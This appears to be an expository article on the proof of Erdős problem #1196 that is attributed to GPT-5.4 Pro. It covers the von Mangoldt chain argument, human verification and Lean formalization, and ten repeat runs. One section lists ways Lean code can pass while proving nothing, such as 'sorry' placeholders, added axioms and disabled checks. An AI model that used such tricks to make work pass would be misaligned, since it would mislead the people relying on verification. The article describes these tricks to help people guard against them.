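For example, a chain can start at 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and divide by a randomly chosen remaining prime factor at each step until it reaches 1. It has a 1/6 chance of containing each of the six divisors with two prime factors, and a 1/4 chance of containing each divisor with one or three. It always contains 210 and 1. Every divisor therefore has a probability of at least 1/6, so a primitive set of divisors of 210 has at most six members. The set {6, 10, 14, 15, 21, 35} reaches this limit. In 1966, D. Lubell used this argument to give a short proof of Emanuel Sperner's theorem about families of sets.

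For #1196, the aim is to hit every n from x upwards with a weight of 1/(n log n). A chain that starts at a single number can hit only the divisors of that number, so the proof uses many starting points. It places a nonnegative *starting mass* b(n) on each number n. The mass then moves down to smaller divisors in proportion to the chain's probabilities. The total mass that passes through n, including any that starts there, is written h(n).

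The starting masses need not add up to 1. Each bit of mass follows a chain that meets A at most once, so

Σ h(a) ≤ total starting mass.

So it is enough to find a random chain and starting masses such that h(n) = 1/(n log n) at every relevant n and the total starting mass is at most 1 + O(1/log x).

### The von Mangoldt function

The chain in the proof takes its probabilities from the *von Mangoldt function*, written Λ. If q is a power of a prime p, including p itself, then Λ(q) = log p. For every other whole number, Λ(q) = 0. So Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) all equal log 2, Λ(9) equals log 3, and Λ(6) is 0 because 6 has two different prime factors.

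The proof needs one property of this function, which holds for every whole number n:

Σ Λ(q) = log n, summed over all divisors q of n.

This follows from the prime factorization of n. If a prime p occurs k times in it, the divisors p, p², …, p^k each contribute log p to the sum, for a total of k log p. The other primes contribute in the same way, and the remaining divisors contribute nothing. The total is the logarithm of the product of all the prime factors, which is log n. For 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute log 2 and the divisor 3 contributes log 3, which add up to log 12.

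Number theorists have long used this identity to study the primes. Scientific American reported that the formula behind the proof was well known in related parts of mathematics, but that nobody had thought to apply it to this type of question.

### The von Mangoldt chain

Dividing the identity by log n gives fractions Λ(q)/log n that add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. For each divisor q of n, the *von Mangoldt chain* moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. It repeats this step from each new number, recalculating the probabilities, until it reaches 1.

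From 12, there are three possible moves:

- Dividing by 2 leads to 6, with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.279.
- Dividing by 3 leads to 4, with probability log 3/log 12 ≈ 0.442.
- Dividing by 4 leads to 3, with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.279.

From 6, the chain moves to 3 with probability 0.387 and to 2 with probability 0.613. From 4, it moves to 2 or straight to 1, each with probability 1/2. From a prime it can only move to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives the following:

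| Route from 12 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12 → 3 → 1 | 0.279 |
| 12 → 4 → 1 | 0.221 |
| 12 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 0.221 |
| 12 → 6 → 2 → 1 | 0.171 |
| 12 → 6 → 3 → 1 | 0.108 |

No route contains both 4 and 6, as neither divides the other. The chain hits 4 with probability 0.442 and 6 with probability 0.279, so it meets the primitive set {4, 6} with probability 0.721. Otherwise it moves directly from 12 to 3, removing two factors of 2 at once, and misses the set. The proof still works, because it requires only that a chain never meets a primitive set twice.

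The chain is more likely to remove large prime factors first. For example, it removes 101 from 202 = 2 × 101 with probability 0.869 and 2 with probability 0.131.

### Choosing the starting masses

For convenience, we can assume that A has no members above some large number X. The final bound is the same for every X, so it also holds for an infinite set, whose sum is the limit of the sums over its members up to X.

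The proof chooses starting masses on the numbers from x to X so that the mass through each n in this range is exactly its target, 1/(n log n). Some of that mass arrives from multiples of n. If the mass through nq is on target, then the amount that moves from nq to n is

1/(nq log(nq)) × Λ(q)/log(nq) = Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)),

where log² means the square of the logarithm. The starting mass at n has to supply the rest of the target:

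b(n) = 1/(n log n) − Σ Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)), summed over q from 2 to X/n.

The proof sets the starting masses one number at a time, working down from X. A number above X/2 has no larger multiples up to X, so it receives no mass from other numbers and its starting mass equals its target. Each smaller number receives mass only from larger numbers, whose totals already match their targets, and its starting mass is the difference between its own target and the mass it receives.

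With X = 12, for example, the numbers from 7 to 12 start with their full targets. About a tenth of the target for 6 arrives from 12, and the rest starts at 6. The number 3 has a target of 0.3034 and receives 0.0706 from 6, 9 and 12 together, so its starting mass is 0.2328.

### Why the starting masses are never negative

This construction would fail if more mass arrived at some n than its target allowed, because b(n) would then be negative. Multiplying through by n, the proof has to show that for every n ≥ 2,

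Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) ≤ 1/log n, summed over all q ≥ 2.

The sum now includes every q, not just those up to X/n. The extra terms are never negative, so proving this version also proves the original.

The two sides of the inequality are nearly equal for large n. The proof compares the sum with a similar one that involves only powers of 2.

The first step is to rewrite the squared logarithm with the formula

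1/log² a = ∫₀^∞ u a^(−u) du, for a > 1.

Taking a = nq separates n from q, and the sum over q becomes Σ Λ(q)/q^(1+u). The second step is a bound on this new sum, for every u > 0:

Σ Λ(q)/q^(1+u) ≤ log 2/(2^u − 1) = log 2 × (2^(−u) + 4^(−u) + 8^(−u) + …).

Putting this bound back into the integral and applying the first formula in reverse gives

Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) ≤ log 2 × Σ 1/log²(2^j n), summed over j = 1, 2, 3, ….

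Now write n as 2^t, so that log(2^j n) = (t + j) log 2. The right-hand side becomes 1/log 2 times the sum of 1/(t + j)². Each term of that sum satisfies

1/(t + j)² < 1/(t + j − 1) − 1/(t + j).

In the sum of these differences, everything cancels except 1/t. The whole expression is therefore less than 1/(t log 2), which equals 1/log n, as required. The May paper uses a slightly sharper estimate in this last step.

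The bound in the second step still needs a reason. It comes from the alternating series

η(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − 1/4^s + …,

which equals (1 − 2^(1−s)) × ζ(s), where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … is the Riemann zeta function. The divisor identity implies that the derivative of log ζ(s) is −Σ Λ(q)/q^s. The derivative of log η(s) is therefore

log 2/(2^(s−1) − 1) − Σ Λ(q)/q^s.

With s = 1 + u, the required bound is equivalent to this derivative never being negative, which means that η does not decrease as s grows beyond 1.

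Mathematicians already knew that η(s) increases with s, and the paper includes a short proof. For each s, η(s) is the average value of 1/(1 + e^(−T)), where T is a random positive number that follows the gamma distribution with shape s. Increasing s has the same effect as adding another independent positive random number to T. This raises the average because 1/(1 + e^(−T)) increases with T.

A weaker inequality would be enough to prove #1196 alone. By Mertens's estimate, described below, the arriving mass exceeds the target by at most a constant times 1/(n log² n). Adding that much extra starting mass at every n would rule out negative values. The additions would total only O(1/log x), which is within the permitted error. The exact inequality matters more for results with no error term, such as the theorem that no primitive set has a larger sum than the primes.

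### Adding up the starting masses

The remaining task is to find the total starting mass. All of it starts at x or above and ends at 1, so every bit crosses below x exactly once. The total is therefore the mass carried by all the moves that go from x or above to below x.

A crossing goes from some nq ≥ x to some n < x and carries a mass of Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)). For a fixed landing point n, the divisor q must be at least x/n, and it must also be at least 2. This gives

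total starting mass ≤ Σ (1/n) × [Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq))],

where the outer sum runs over n < x and the inner sum over q ≥ max(2, x/n). The paper reaches the same expression by rearranging the sums that define b(n).

The inner sum requires an estimate that Franz Mertens proved in the nineteenth century:

Σ Λ(q)/q = log t + O(1), summed over all q ≤ t,

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below a fixed constant. This, too, follows largely from the divisor identity. Adding the identity over all whole numbers up to N gives log 1 + log 2 + … + log N on one side, which is N log N + O(N). On the other side, each Λ(q) appears once for every multiple of q up to N, or about N/q times. Rounding N/q to a whole number changes the total by at most the sum of Λ(q) up to N, and Pafnuty Chebyshev had shown that this sum is O(N). Dividing everything by N gives Mertens's estimate.

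The estimate means that the weights Λ(q)/q accumulate at the same rate as the integral of 1/t, apart from a bounded error. For any starting point y ≥ 2, the sum over q ≥ y is therefore close to an integral with a simple value:

∫ dt/(t log²(nt)) from y to ∞ = 1/log(ny).

The function 1/log²(nt) decreases as t grows, so the bounded error in Mertens's estimate changes the answer by at most a constant times its first value, 1/log²(ny). With y = max(2, x/n), the product ny is at least x. Hence, for every n below x,

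Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) ≤ 1/log x + O(1/log² x), summed over q ≥ max(2, x/n).

The right-hand side no longer depends on n. What remains is to multiply by 1/n and add over all n below x. The sum of 1/n over this range is log x + O(1), so

total starting mass ≤ (log x + O(1)) × (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x).

Since h(a) = 1/(a log a) for every member a of A, the Erdős sum of A is at most this total, which completes the proof.

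For x = 1,000,000, the sum of 1/n is about 14.39 and log x is about 13.82, so the main part of the bound is 14.39/13.82 ≈ 1.04. The full bound also includes the error in the inner sum. When the mass crosses below a million, about 0.072 of it lands on 1, about 0.036 lands on 2, and the share landing on each n is proportional to 1/n.

The proof uses the assumption that A is primitive only once, to ensure that no chain contains more than one member of A. The rest of the argument concerns all whole numbers and does not involve A.

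### The Mertens chain and the factor e^γ

Erdős's 1935 argument fits the same framework but uses the Mertens chain, which always divides n by its largest prime factor, P(n). From 12, this chain always goes 12 → 4 → 2 → 1, a route that the von Mangoldt chain takes with probability 0.221.

The Mertens chain's hitting probabilities are easiest to find by building the chain upwards from 1. The construction goes through the primes in increasing order. At each prime p, it multiplies the current number by p with probability 1/p. If it multiplies, it tries p again; otherwise, it moves on to the next prime. The last prime added is always the largest prime factor, so reading the sequence downwards gives the Mertens chain.

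To reach 12, the procedure must succeed twice with 2, fail once with 2, and then succeed with 3. The probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/24. In general, the probability of hitting n is

(1/n) × the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes p < P(n).

This is the density that Erdős's argument assigns to n. A total mass of 1 starts at the number 1, so these densities add up to at most 1 over any primitive set, as Erdős showed by other means.

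The loss comes from comparing these probabilities with the target, 1/(n log n):

| n | Largest prime factor | Hitting probability ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 101 | 0.56 |
| 202 = 2 × 101 | 101 | 0.64 |
| 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 | 3 | 1.24 |
| 1,024 = 2^10 | 2 | 6.93 |

The Mertens chain hits 1,024 almost seven times as often as necessary, but 101 only a little more than half as often. When P(n) is large, the ratio of actual to necessary frequency is about e^(−γ) × log n/log P(n), by Mertens's product theorem. The worst case is large primes, where the ratio is e^(−γ) ≈ 0.561. Bringing those primes up to the target means multiplying all the mass by e^γ ≈ 1.781, which raises the bound from 1 to e^γ even though the extra mass at numbers like 1,024 is wasted.

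Choosing the starting masses as in the new proof would not fix the Mertens chain, which always moves from 2,048, 3,072, 5,120 and 7,168 to 1,024. If those four numbers had their target masses, they would send a total of 0.0001432 to 1,024, which is more than its target of 0.0001409, so the starting mass there would have to be negative. In the blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Tao attributes the imbalance to repeated division by the largest prime, which increasingly favours numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small.

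Under the von Mangoldt chain, 1,024 receives less than a seventh of its target from these four numbers combined. Most of their mass goes elsewhere, because removing a small prime, such as 3 from 3,072, is only one of several possible moves.

A commenter on Bloom's page for the problem identified the general reason. Under the von Mangoldt chain, the mass that arrives at n is a sum of terms Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)), which depend on the size of n but not on its prime factors. This is consistent with a target that depends only on size, such as 1/(n log n). The Mertens chain, however, can reach n only from np, where p is a prime at least as large as the largest prime factor of n. So 1,024, which is a power of 2, receives mass from its product with every prime, while 101 receives mass only from its products with primes of at least 101.

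The Mertens chain cannot give a bound below e^γ, whatever the starting masses, because it meets any L-primitive set at most once and e^γ is the best possible bound for those sets. The von Mangoldt chain avoids this limit because it can meet an L-primitive set more than once. For example, the set {202, 404, 606} is L-primitive, and the von Mangoldt chain can move from 404 to 202 by dividing by 2, while the Mertens chain goes from 404 to 4.

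### Which parts came from GPT-5.4 Pro

The raw output contained the bound 1 + O(1/log x) and the main idea, but not in the form above. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, the model proposed the approach through Markov chains, random processes whose next step depends only on the current position. Tao described the von Mangoldt process as a prominent feature of the original run. He added in his blog post that the AI-assisted proofs did not use quite the same notation and framework as the paper.

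The original chain probably ran upwards. Chojecki, whose solution of #858 borrowed the method, refers in a thread on Erdős Problems to the "sub-Markov chains" of the #1196 solution. In a sub-Markov chain, the probabilities of the possible moves can add up to less than 1, and the process may simply stop. The downward von Mangoldt chain is not of this type, since its probabilities always add up to exactly 1. Its upward counterpart is. That chain moves from n to nq with probability

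log n × Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)),

and the inequality that kept the starting masses from being negative also ensures that these probabilities add up to at most 1.

In the upward version, the mass that reaches n from n/q is Λ(q)/(n log² n). Summing this over all divisors q of n gives exactly 1/(n log n), by the divisor identity. Divisors with n/q below x contribute nothing, because no mass passes through numbers that small, so starting mass at n replaces their share. The total starting mass is then the same double sum as before, and the upper limit X is not needed.

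A later exchange with a language model about the original chat supports the same conclusion. The model's summary, posted on Bloom's page, lists a recurrence over predecessors, a one-hit property and a manageable "source mass" among the features that made the approach work. This is weaker evidence than the comments of mathematicians who read the proof, because a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong.

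According to the paper's AI disclosure, people suggested the downward chain and the exact inequality, including the bound based on powers of 2, while working with GPT-5.4 Pro on the theorem about the primes. The raw proof of #1196 therefore probably used a rougher estimate at that point, which would have been enough for a result with an error term.

| Part of the argument | Likely origin |
|---|---|
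| The bound 1 + O(1/log x) | Raw output |
| A random chain that meets A at most once | Raw output |
| Moves weighted by Λ | Raw output |
| Starting masses with a total near 1 | Raw output, in a different form |
| The downward chain with an upper limit X | May 2026 paper |
| The exact inequality for the starting masses | May 2026 paper, from human suggestions |
| The comparison with the Mertens chain | Forum discussion and May 2026 paper |

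Tao commented on Bloom's page that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to cover routine steps at length without emphasizing the most original and important ones. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant.

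## How the proof was checked

Specialists were treating GPT-5.4 Pro's proof as correct within about four days of the run, and a computer check confirmed the theorem within three weeks. Price could help little with either step because he lacked the training to judge the argument.

### The first readers

Barreto read the proof first and alerted specialists. Lichtman, Tao and others examined it publicly in the problem's discussion thread.

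The thread on Bloom's page helps to date their acceptance. Tao took for granted there that the proof works. He remarked that the model had perhaps been lucky to find "the one approach that actually worked", and suggested publishing a record of its reasoning. Someone replied with a link to Price's chat, and on 17 April another user continued that chat to question the model. Tao therefore probably made the remark by 17 April, four days after the run.

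No published account describes a specialist finding a mathematical error. Tao's doubts were about how the model found the idea and how many failed runs went unreported. Journalists were more cautious at first. The Decoder wrote that the model had "reportedly" found a solution and that formal verification was under way. The same article quoted Tao's favourable comments, so he had formed his opinion before the verification was finished.

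The argument was easier to check because it was short and used familiar facts about primes. Lichtman's earlier work also provided a quick test for false proofs. The bound in #1196 fails for L-primitive sets, the looser class that Lichtman had defined, so any argument that would also work for those sets must contain a mistake. The new proof passes this test because its random chain can meet an L-primitive set more than once. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* makes this comparison only in retrospect, but a specialist could have made it in minutes.

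Other AI proofs have taken much longer to judge. Castelvecchi describes First Proof, a trial in February 2026 in which specialists set questions whose answers they had not published. Anyone could submit AI-generated solutions. In late May it was still unclear whether some were correct.

### The defects of the raw output

In a post on X, quoted by Physics World, Lichtman called the output a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. But he told Scientific American that the raw output was "quite poor". The two remarks are compatible if he was praising the argument and criticizing the writing.

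The proof's idea is easier to see when the random chain runs downward, because the divisor identity then makes it obvious that the probabilities add up to 1. GPT-5.4 Pro probably used the upward version, whose more complicated formula gives little hint of where it comes from. A reader has to reverse the chain to see the simple identity behind it.

The argument also illustrates Tao's complaint about how much space AI-generated proofs give to routine steps. Estimating the total starting mass takes several lines of calculation that are standard for an analytic number theorist, while the original step, choosing Λ for the weights, takes only one.

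A contributor to the thread later pointed out that this choice both fixes the mass leaving each number and gives the right total where the mass crosses below x. A proof written for human readers would normally draw attention to this.

Without such guidance, a reader has to examine every step equally carefully. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard University, told Castelvecchi that AI models can produce convincing text that takes a long time to check for mistakes.

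### The Lean proof

Barreto used Gauss, an *autoformalization agent* made by Math Inc., to produce a proof in Lean. The Lean proof was complete by 4 May, but the exact date is uncertain. An autoformalization agent is a program that turns ordinary mathematical writing into code that Lean can check. It typically writes a formal statement of the theorem, divides the proof into smaller lemmas, and writes code for each one. When Lean rejects a step, the agent revises the code and tries again. The work is complete when Lean accepts the main theorem and everything it depends on.

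Gauss had needed considerable human help on an earlier project, when Math Inc. used it to formalize a strong version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given size. This took about 25,000 lines of Lean, and people guided the work and reviewed key lemmas. According to a discussion between Poiroux and Rute (2025) in the Lean community's online chat, people wrote a detailed plan, called a blueprint, and refined its statements and proofs when Gauss struggled. Castelvecchi describes the formalization of #1196 as automatic, which suggests that Gauss needed much less help this time.

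According to *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Math Inc. formalized "a version of our proof" in Lean, meaning the proof in the paper. The Lean code may not follow GPT-5.4 Pro's raw output line by line. It confirms the theorem, but it doesn't show that every sentence the model wrote was correct, because people could have repaired small errors while rewriting the argument.

On Bloom's website, "Proved (Lean)" means the conjecture is true and Lean has verified a proof. A separate entry on each page records whether the problem has a formal statement, which is a much weaker claim. In 2026, Google DeepMind's agent attempted hundreds of open problems that had formal statements, and nearly all stayed open.

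### What a Lean check does not settle

Lean code does not always prove what it appears to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom, who needed a reliable check for their benchmark of open problems, list several ways in which it can mislead:

- The code can contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
- It can assume the desired result as an axiom.
- It can redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial.
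- It can switch off part of the checking.

Their benchmark therefore uses a separate program called Comparator. It compares the theorem with a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs.

Even then, someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. For #1196, a single constant C in the error term C/log x has to work for every x and every primitive set. If the formal version allowed a different C for each set, Lean would still accept a proof of it, but the theorem would be almost worthless, because the sum for a primitive set is always finite and a large enough C would cover any excess.

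Infinite sums can also make a formal statement misleading, because Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it does not converge. A formal upper bound can then hold for a sum that grows without limit. This convention does not affect #1196, where the sums always converge, but a careless statement of another problem could be provable only because of it.

Experts make slips in ordinary writing too. Tao's blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, as posted on 4 May, states the revised Banks–Martin conjecture for sets of odd numbers with "at most" k prime factors, where the paper has "at least". The blog's version is false for k = 2, because the set {3} has an Erdős sum of about 0.303, while the supposed upper limit is the sum for {9}, about 0.051. A specialist would quickly see what Tao meant. A Lean proof could establish that the blog's version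 is false, but not which theorem he had intended.

Erdős's wording can also be ambiguous. Problem #741 asks about the "density" of certain sets, a word with several technical meanings. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Google DeepMind's agent disproved one reading of the first part and proved another, while a third is still open. Problem #1196 is much less ambiguous, because divisibility, logarithms and sums have standard definitions.

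Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is new, so it would also accept a correct formal proof of #333, which Erdős had settled in 1977. For #1196, it was harder to judge whether the method was new than whether the theorem was. One contributor to the thread used Google's Gemini to search for related work and found connections between later AI proofs of #1196 and existing research on random prime factorizations, particularly that of the mathematician Richard Arratia.

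A proof can also pass the check before anyone understands it. David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about science, argues that the field gains less when this happens, because people can't always follow proofs written for Lean. François Charton of the start-up AxiomMath replied in Physics World that software can translate a Lean proof back into ordinary mathematical language. This would make the steps readable, but a mathematician would still have to work out which ones matter.

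A formal theorem can leave out information contained in its proof, as happened with Problem #74, about colouring graphs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that a function with certain properties exists. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the argument appears to work for functions growing at the rate of log n/log log n, but this is not in the verified theorem, so someone had to read the proof to find it.

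### What a person without training can do

Someone who gets a promising proof from a language model can do useful work without being able to follow the proof, but at some point a mathematician has to take part. The presenter Charlotte McDonald said on BBC's *More or Less* that the public can make sense of photography or journalism for themselves, but not of mathematics. The following steps start with the checks that take the least effort.

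1. **Find out whether the problem is still open.** Read its page and discussion thread, then search for the statement in different wording. A model with internet access can help, preferably in a new chat so that the search does not influence the proof. This step often changes the outcome. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Google DeepMind solved four Erdős problems in January 2026 and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

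The search can miss an obscure source. Neel Somani used AI to find an elegant proof of #281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. Another user then noticed that an old theorem by Rogers led quickly to the answer. That theorem had rarely been cited and did not seem to be available online, which may explain why AI tools missed it.

2. **Ask a second model to look for errors.** Use a fresh chat, and a different company's model if possible. Ask for the exact theorem that the text proves, a list of the outside results it uses, and numerical tests of its formulas. Specific objections are more useful than a general verdict, because the user can ask the first model to answer them and show both sides to a mathematician.

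A second model can miss errors, as happened with a poster about #1196. One user in the thread had ChatGPT draw the poster, and another used GPT-5.5 Thinking to help list four major errors and a minor one, but later had to amend one of the corrections. The first user asked AI to look for further errors and posted a new version. A reader then found that the new version allowed a probability to be slightly greater than 1.

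3. **Try to obtain a Lean proof.** Barreto had done this before #1196. For #728, he used Aristotle, a system made by the start-up Harmonic, to certify the solution. Before relying on the result, ask a mathematician to compare the formal statement with the original problem, and ask someone who knows Lean to check for placeholders and extra axioms. Failure to produce a formal proof does not show that the argument is wrong, because Mathlib may lack results that the argument needs.

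Lean's acceptance of a proof can be misleading if the statement proved is easier than the intended problem. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on #124, and within hours it produced a proof that Lean accepted. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the statement followed from a known result. The proof was valid, but the harder version was still open.

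4. **Approach a specialist.** Someone who has published on the problem is the best choice, though a mathematics student such as Barreto can help to decide whether the proof deserves that person's time. Send the exact claim, the shortest available proof, the original chat and the results of the earlier checks. Say plainly which parts no human has verified. Bloom's complaint about very long AI-generated papers suggests that nobody will read a longer submission.

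Specialists can be wrong on a first reading too. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and had nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted partial progress on #1102 that he had made without AI. Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but after several messages van Doorn convinced him that the argument was correct. Van Doorn could do this because he understood his own proof. If Tao had raised a mistaken objection to the proof of #1196, Price would have needed someone else to answer it.

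## Whether the result was luck: the reasoning summary and ten repeat runs

We can't tell from a correct proof how likely the model was to find it. GPT-5.4 Pro might prove #1196 on most attempts, or Price's run might have been a rare success. To find out, mathematicians examined the record of the original run and then ten new runs.

### The reasoning summary

ChatGPT's summary of the model's reasoning on #1196 is 55 pages long, according to one reader. Tao read it after another contributor to the thread on Bloom's page posted the link.

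The idea of a random chain came up early. Tao recognized it as the approach of Lubell's proof of Sperner's theorem. About halfway through, the model seemed to abandon this idea for quite different ones, and at one point it started looking for counterexamples. It then returned to random chains, but with weights close to those of the Mertens chain, which can't give a bound below e^γ ≈ 1.781.

The von Mangoldt function, which removes that obstacle, never appears in the summary, so readers can follow the search almost to the proof but can't follow the decisive step. Tao called the process chaotic and full of dead ends, though he added that many mathematicians' early thoughts about a problem are probably just as chaotic.

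The gap doesn't show that the model produced the function without working toward it, because a summary of 80 minutes of reasoning leaves out a great deal. OpenAI keeps the full version private. One contributor attributed this to fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on OpenAI's model output.

### Questioning the model afterwards

On 17 April a computer scientist interested in language models tried to recover the missing step by continuing Price's chat. GPT-5.4 Thinking, another version of the model, wrote the questions, and GPT-5.4 Pro answered them. To justify the exercise, GPT-5.4 Thinking cited OpenAI's research and wrote that follow-up questions can bring out reasoning that a model has not yet put into words, especially if it still has access to its hidden reasoning.

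Tao found the answers somewhat helpful but "frustratingly opaque" at the most important points. He wanted to know where the von Mangoldt idea first appeared and why the model kept it when it dropped so many others. Solving a problem requires both a good idea and a way to filter out bad ones, and he could see little filtering in the summary.

The computer scientist then had GPT-5.4 Thinking dig further, using Tao's post as a guide. This second round didn't find the moment of discovery either, but it produced an explanation of why the idea survived, which was that its defects were easier to repair. Each doubt about the idea led to a specific check, such as whether the chain could meet a primitive set more than once, and the check succeeded. A competing approach based on each number's smallest prime factor still had the same defect after several attempted repairs. On this account, the model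 had no overall plan and kept whatever it could fix.

That may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Tao's post had already indicated what sort of explanation he wanted, and nobody outside OpenAI could compare the answers with the hidden reasoning. A model could also have produced the same account from the finished proof, since any flaws in an approach that succeeded must have been fixable.

Another contributor's earlier attempt to work backwards from the proof with GPT-5.4 Thinking gives a better idea of how the step might have happened. Suppose a chain moves from n to n/q with probability w(q)/C(n), where the weights w are still unknown and C(n) is the sum of w(q) over all divisors q of n. For the proof to work, the mass arriving at each number must not noticeably exceed its target. The formula for that mass contains both log n and C(n), and GPT-5.4 Thinking's output strongly favoured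 setting them equal, because otherwise the sum "has no reason to simplify".

That one decision determines all the weights:

- For n = 1, w(1) = log 1 = 0.
- For n = 2, w(2) = log 2, and likewise w(3) = log 3.
- For n = 4, w(2) + w(4) = log 4, so w(4) = log 2.
- For n = 6, w(2) + w(3) + w(6) = log 6, so w(6) = 0.

Continuing in this way gives exactly the von Mangoldt function. GPT-5.4 Pro could have reached it by guessing a form that simplifies the algebra. Mathematicians often do this, and the step is small enough for a summary to omit. But the reconstruction started from a known proof, and the contributor who posted it called the reasons "rather ad hoc".

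### Was the von Mangoldt chain a lucky choice?

Tao first suggested that the model had been lucky after he compared the von Mangoldt chain with similar ones. The closest alternative removes one prime factor at each step, moving from n to n/p with probability v log p/log n, where v is the number of times p divides n. This *prime chain* looks just as natural, and it can't jump over a number by removing two factors at once.

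The hard part is finding a suitable *invariant weight*, which assigns a mass to every number so that the mass arriving from multiples of n equals the mass at n. Barreto found an explicit invariant weight for the prime chain. It is close to 1/(n log n) for many numbers, but its denominator also contains v! for each prime that divides n exactly v times. For 1,024 = 2^10, this makes the weight smaller by a factor of 10! = 3,628,800, far below the target that #1196 requires. Tao had met a similar problem in his work on the Collatz problem, and it was the main reason his paper was so complicated. He called the absence of this problem from the von Mangoldt chain "a minor miracle".

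According to one reply, the chain's success was "not exactly luck", because the mass arriving at n need not depend on n's prime factors. An invariant weight can therefore depend only on the size of n.

With the prime chain, the factors do matter. It always moves from 2,048 to 1,024, because 2 is the only prime factor of 2,048, but it moves from 2,042 = 2 × 1,021 to 1,021 with probability only 0.091. The von Mangoldt chain makes each of these moves with probability 0.091, since 2,048 and 2,042 are almost the same size.

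The mathematician Will Sawin probably made this argument. The saved copy of the thread omits names, but the commenter mentions having written down a formula for the von Mangoldt chain's invariant weight. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* credits that formula to Sawin and Barreto independently, and the commenter refers to Barreto as someone else.

The same commenter pointed out that a chain can have many invariant weights. The factorials came from the way Barreto had obtained an explicit formula, so the prime chain did not have to involve them. Tao agreed, and now expected the prime chain to have another invariant weight close to 1/(n log n), though perhaps with a far messier formula. The von Mangoldt chain was therefore probably not the only one that could work, but it was unusually easy to use.

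This explains why the method works but doesn't show how likely a language model is to find it. The commenter still suspected "some luck" in the discovery, because AI did not yet do well enough on similar problems to make such discoveries every time.

### Survivor bias

Tao's broader concern, which heise online also reported, was *survivor bias*, the distortion from seeing only successes. Users were running these models thousands of times on Erdős problems and reporting almost none of the failures. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. The summary of the successful run might then show no coherent strategy because the run had none.

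Adamczewski and Bloom quote his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where he returned to the point: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They describe announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator, meaning that the total number of attempts is unknown.

In the thread, Tao proposed that someone run more instances on #1196, with internet access turned off so that the instances couldn't find the published solution. He asked anyone who did this to announce it beforehand and commit to reporting the results whatever they were.

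### Arb Research's ten runs

Arb Research, a research consultancy, ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten times, with a request not to search the internet, and shared the outputs with Tao. Eight runs claimed a proof. The other two only rated the conjecture as plausible. Gavin Leech of Arb later supplied the running times and the length of each answer:

| Run | Time | Length of answer (bytes) | Claimed a proof? |
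|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65m 11s | 6,826 | No |
| 2 | 58m 55s | 5,477 | Yes |
| 3 | 57m 4s | 4,318 | Yes |
| 4 | 52m 10s | 4,502 | Yes |
| 5 | 53m 23s | 4,060 | Yes |
| 6 | 47m 23s | 4,920 | Yes |
| 7 | 67m 27s | 4,933 | Yes |
| 8 | 2m 11s | 8,780 | No |
| 9 | 37m 36s | 5,919 | Yes |
| 10 | 62m 37s | 5,279 | Yes |

All eight runs that claimed a proof were faster than Price's, which had taken 80 minutes and 17 seconds. The ten runs took about 8 hours and 24 minutes in total, an average of 63 minutes per claimed proof. Leech did not know why run 8 had stopped after two minutes but thought it might have been a technical fault. The two runs without a proof gave the longest answers.

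Almost all the new runs used a random chain with suitable hitting probabilities, many of them under the name "Lubell method". In the original summary, this idea had appeared and then disappeared. None of the new runs highlighted the von Mangoldt chain.

Several runs instead proved a sharper statement than Price's. They found a weight ν such that the sum of ν(a) over any primitive set is at most 1, with no error term. The weight is

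ν(n) = ∫₁^∞ log n/(ζ(s) n^s) ds, for n > 1,

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Large n make n^(−s) shrink quickly as s increases, so most of the integral comes from values of s just above 1. There 1/ζ(s) is close to s − 1. Writing u for s − 1 gives

ν(n) ≈ (log n/n) × ∫₀^∞ u n^(−u) du = 1/(n log n).

The relative error is at most a constant times 1/log n, so the new statement implies the bound 1 + O(1/log x) that Price had obtained.

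This ν is also an invariant weight for the von Mangoldt chain. The chains in runs 4 and 7 came from attaching random timers to prime factors. According to the May paper, several of Arb's proofs implicitly contained a continuous "zeta process", whose downward jumps follow the von Mangoldt chain exactly. Some of the runs were therefore closer to the original method than their wording suggested.

Tao concluded that #1196 has several natural solutions and is quite tractable by these methods. He thought that earlier researchers had settled on a less effective first step, moving the problem into a continuous setting, while the AI runs stayed with whole numbers. Another contributor objected that Erdős's 1935 argument doesn't use a continuous setting, since it sorts whole numbers into separate classes. Tao then restated the difference, saying that the older arguments mainly used a number's size and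 its largest prime factor, while the new ones use all its prime factors.

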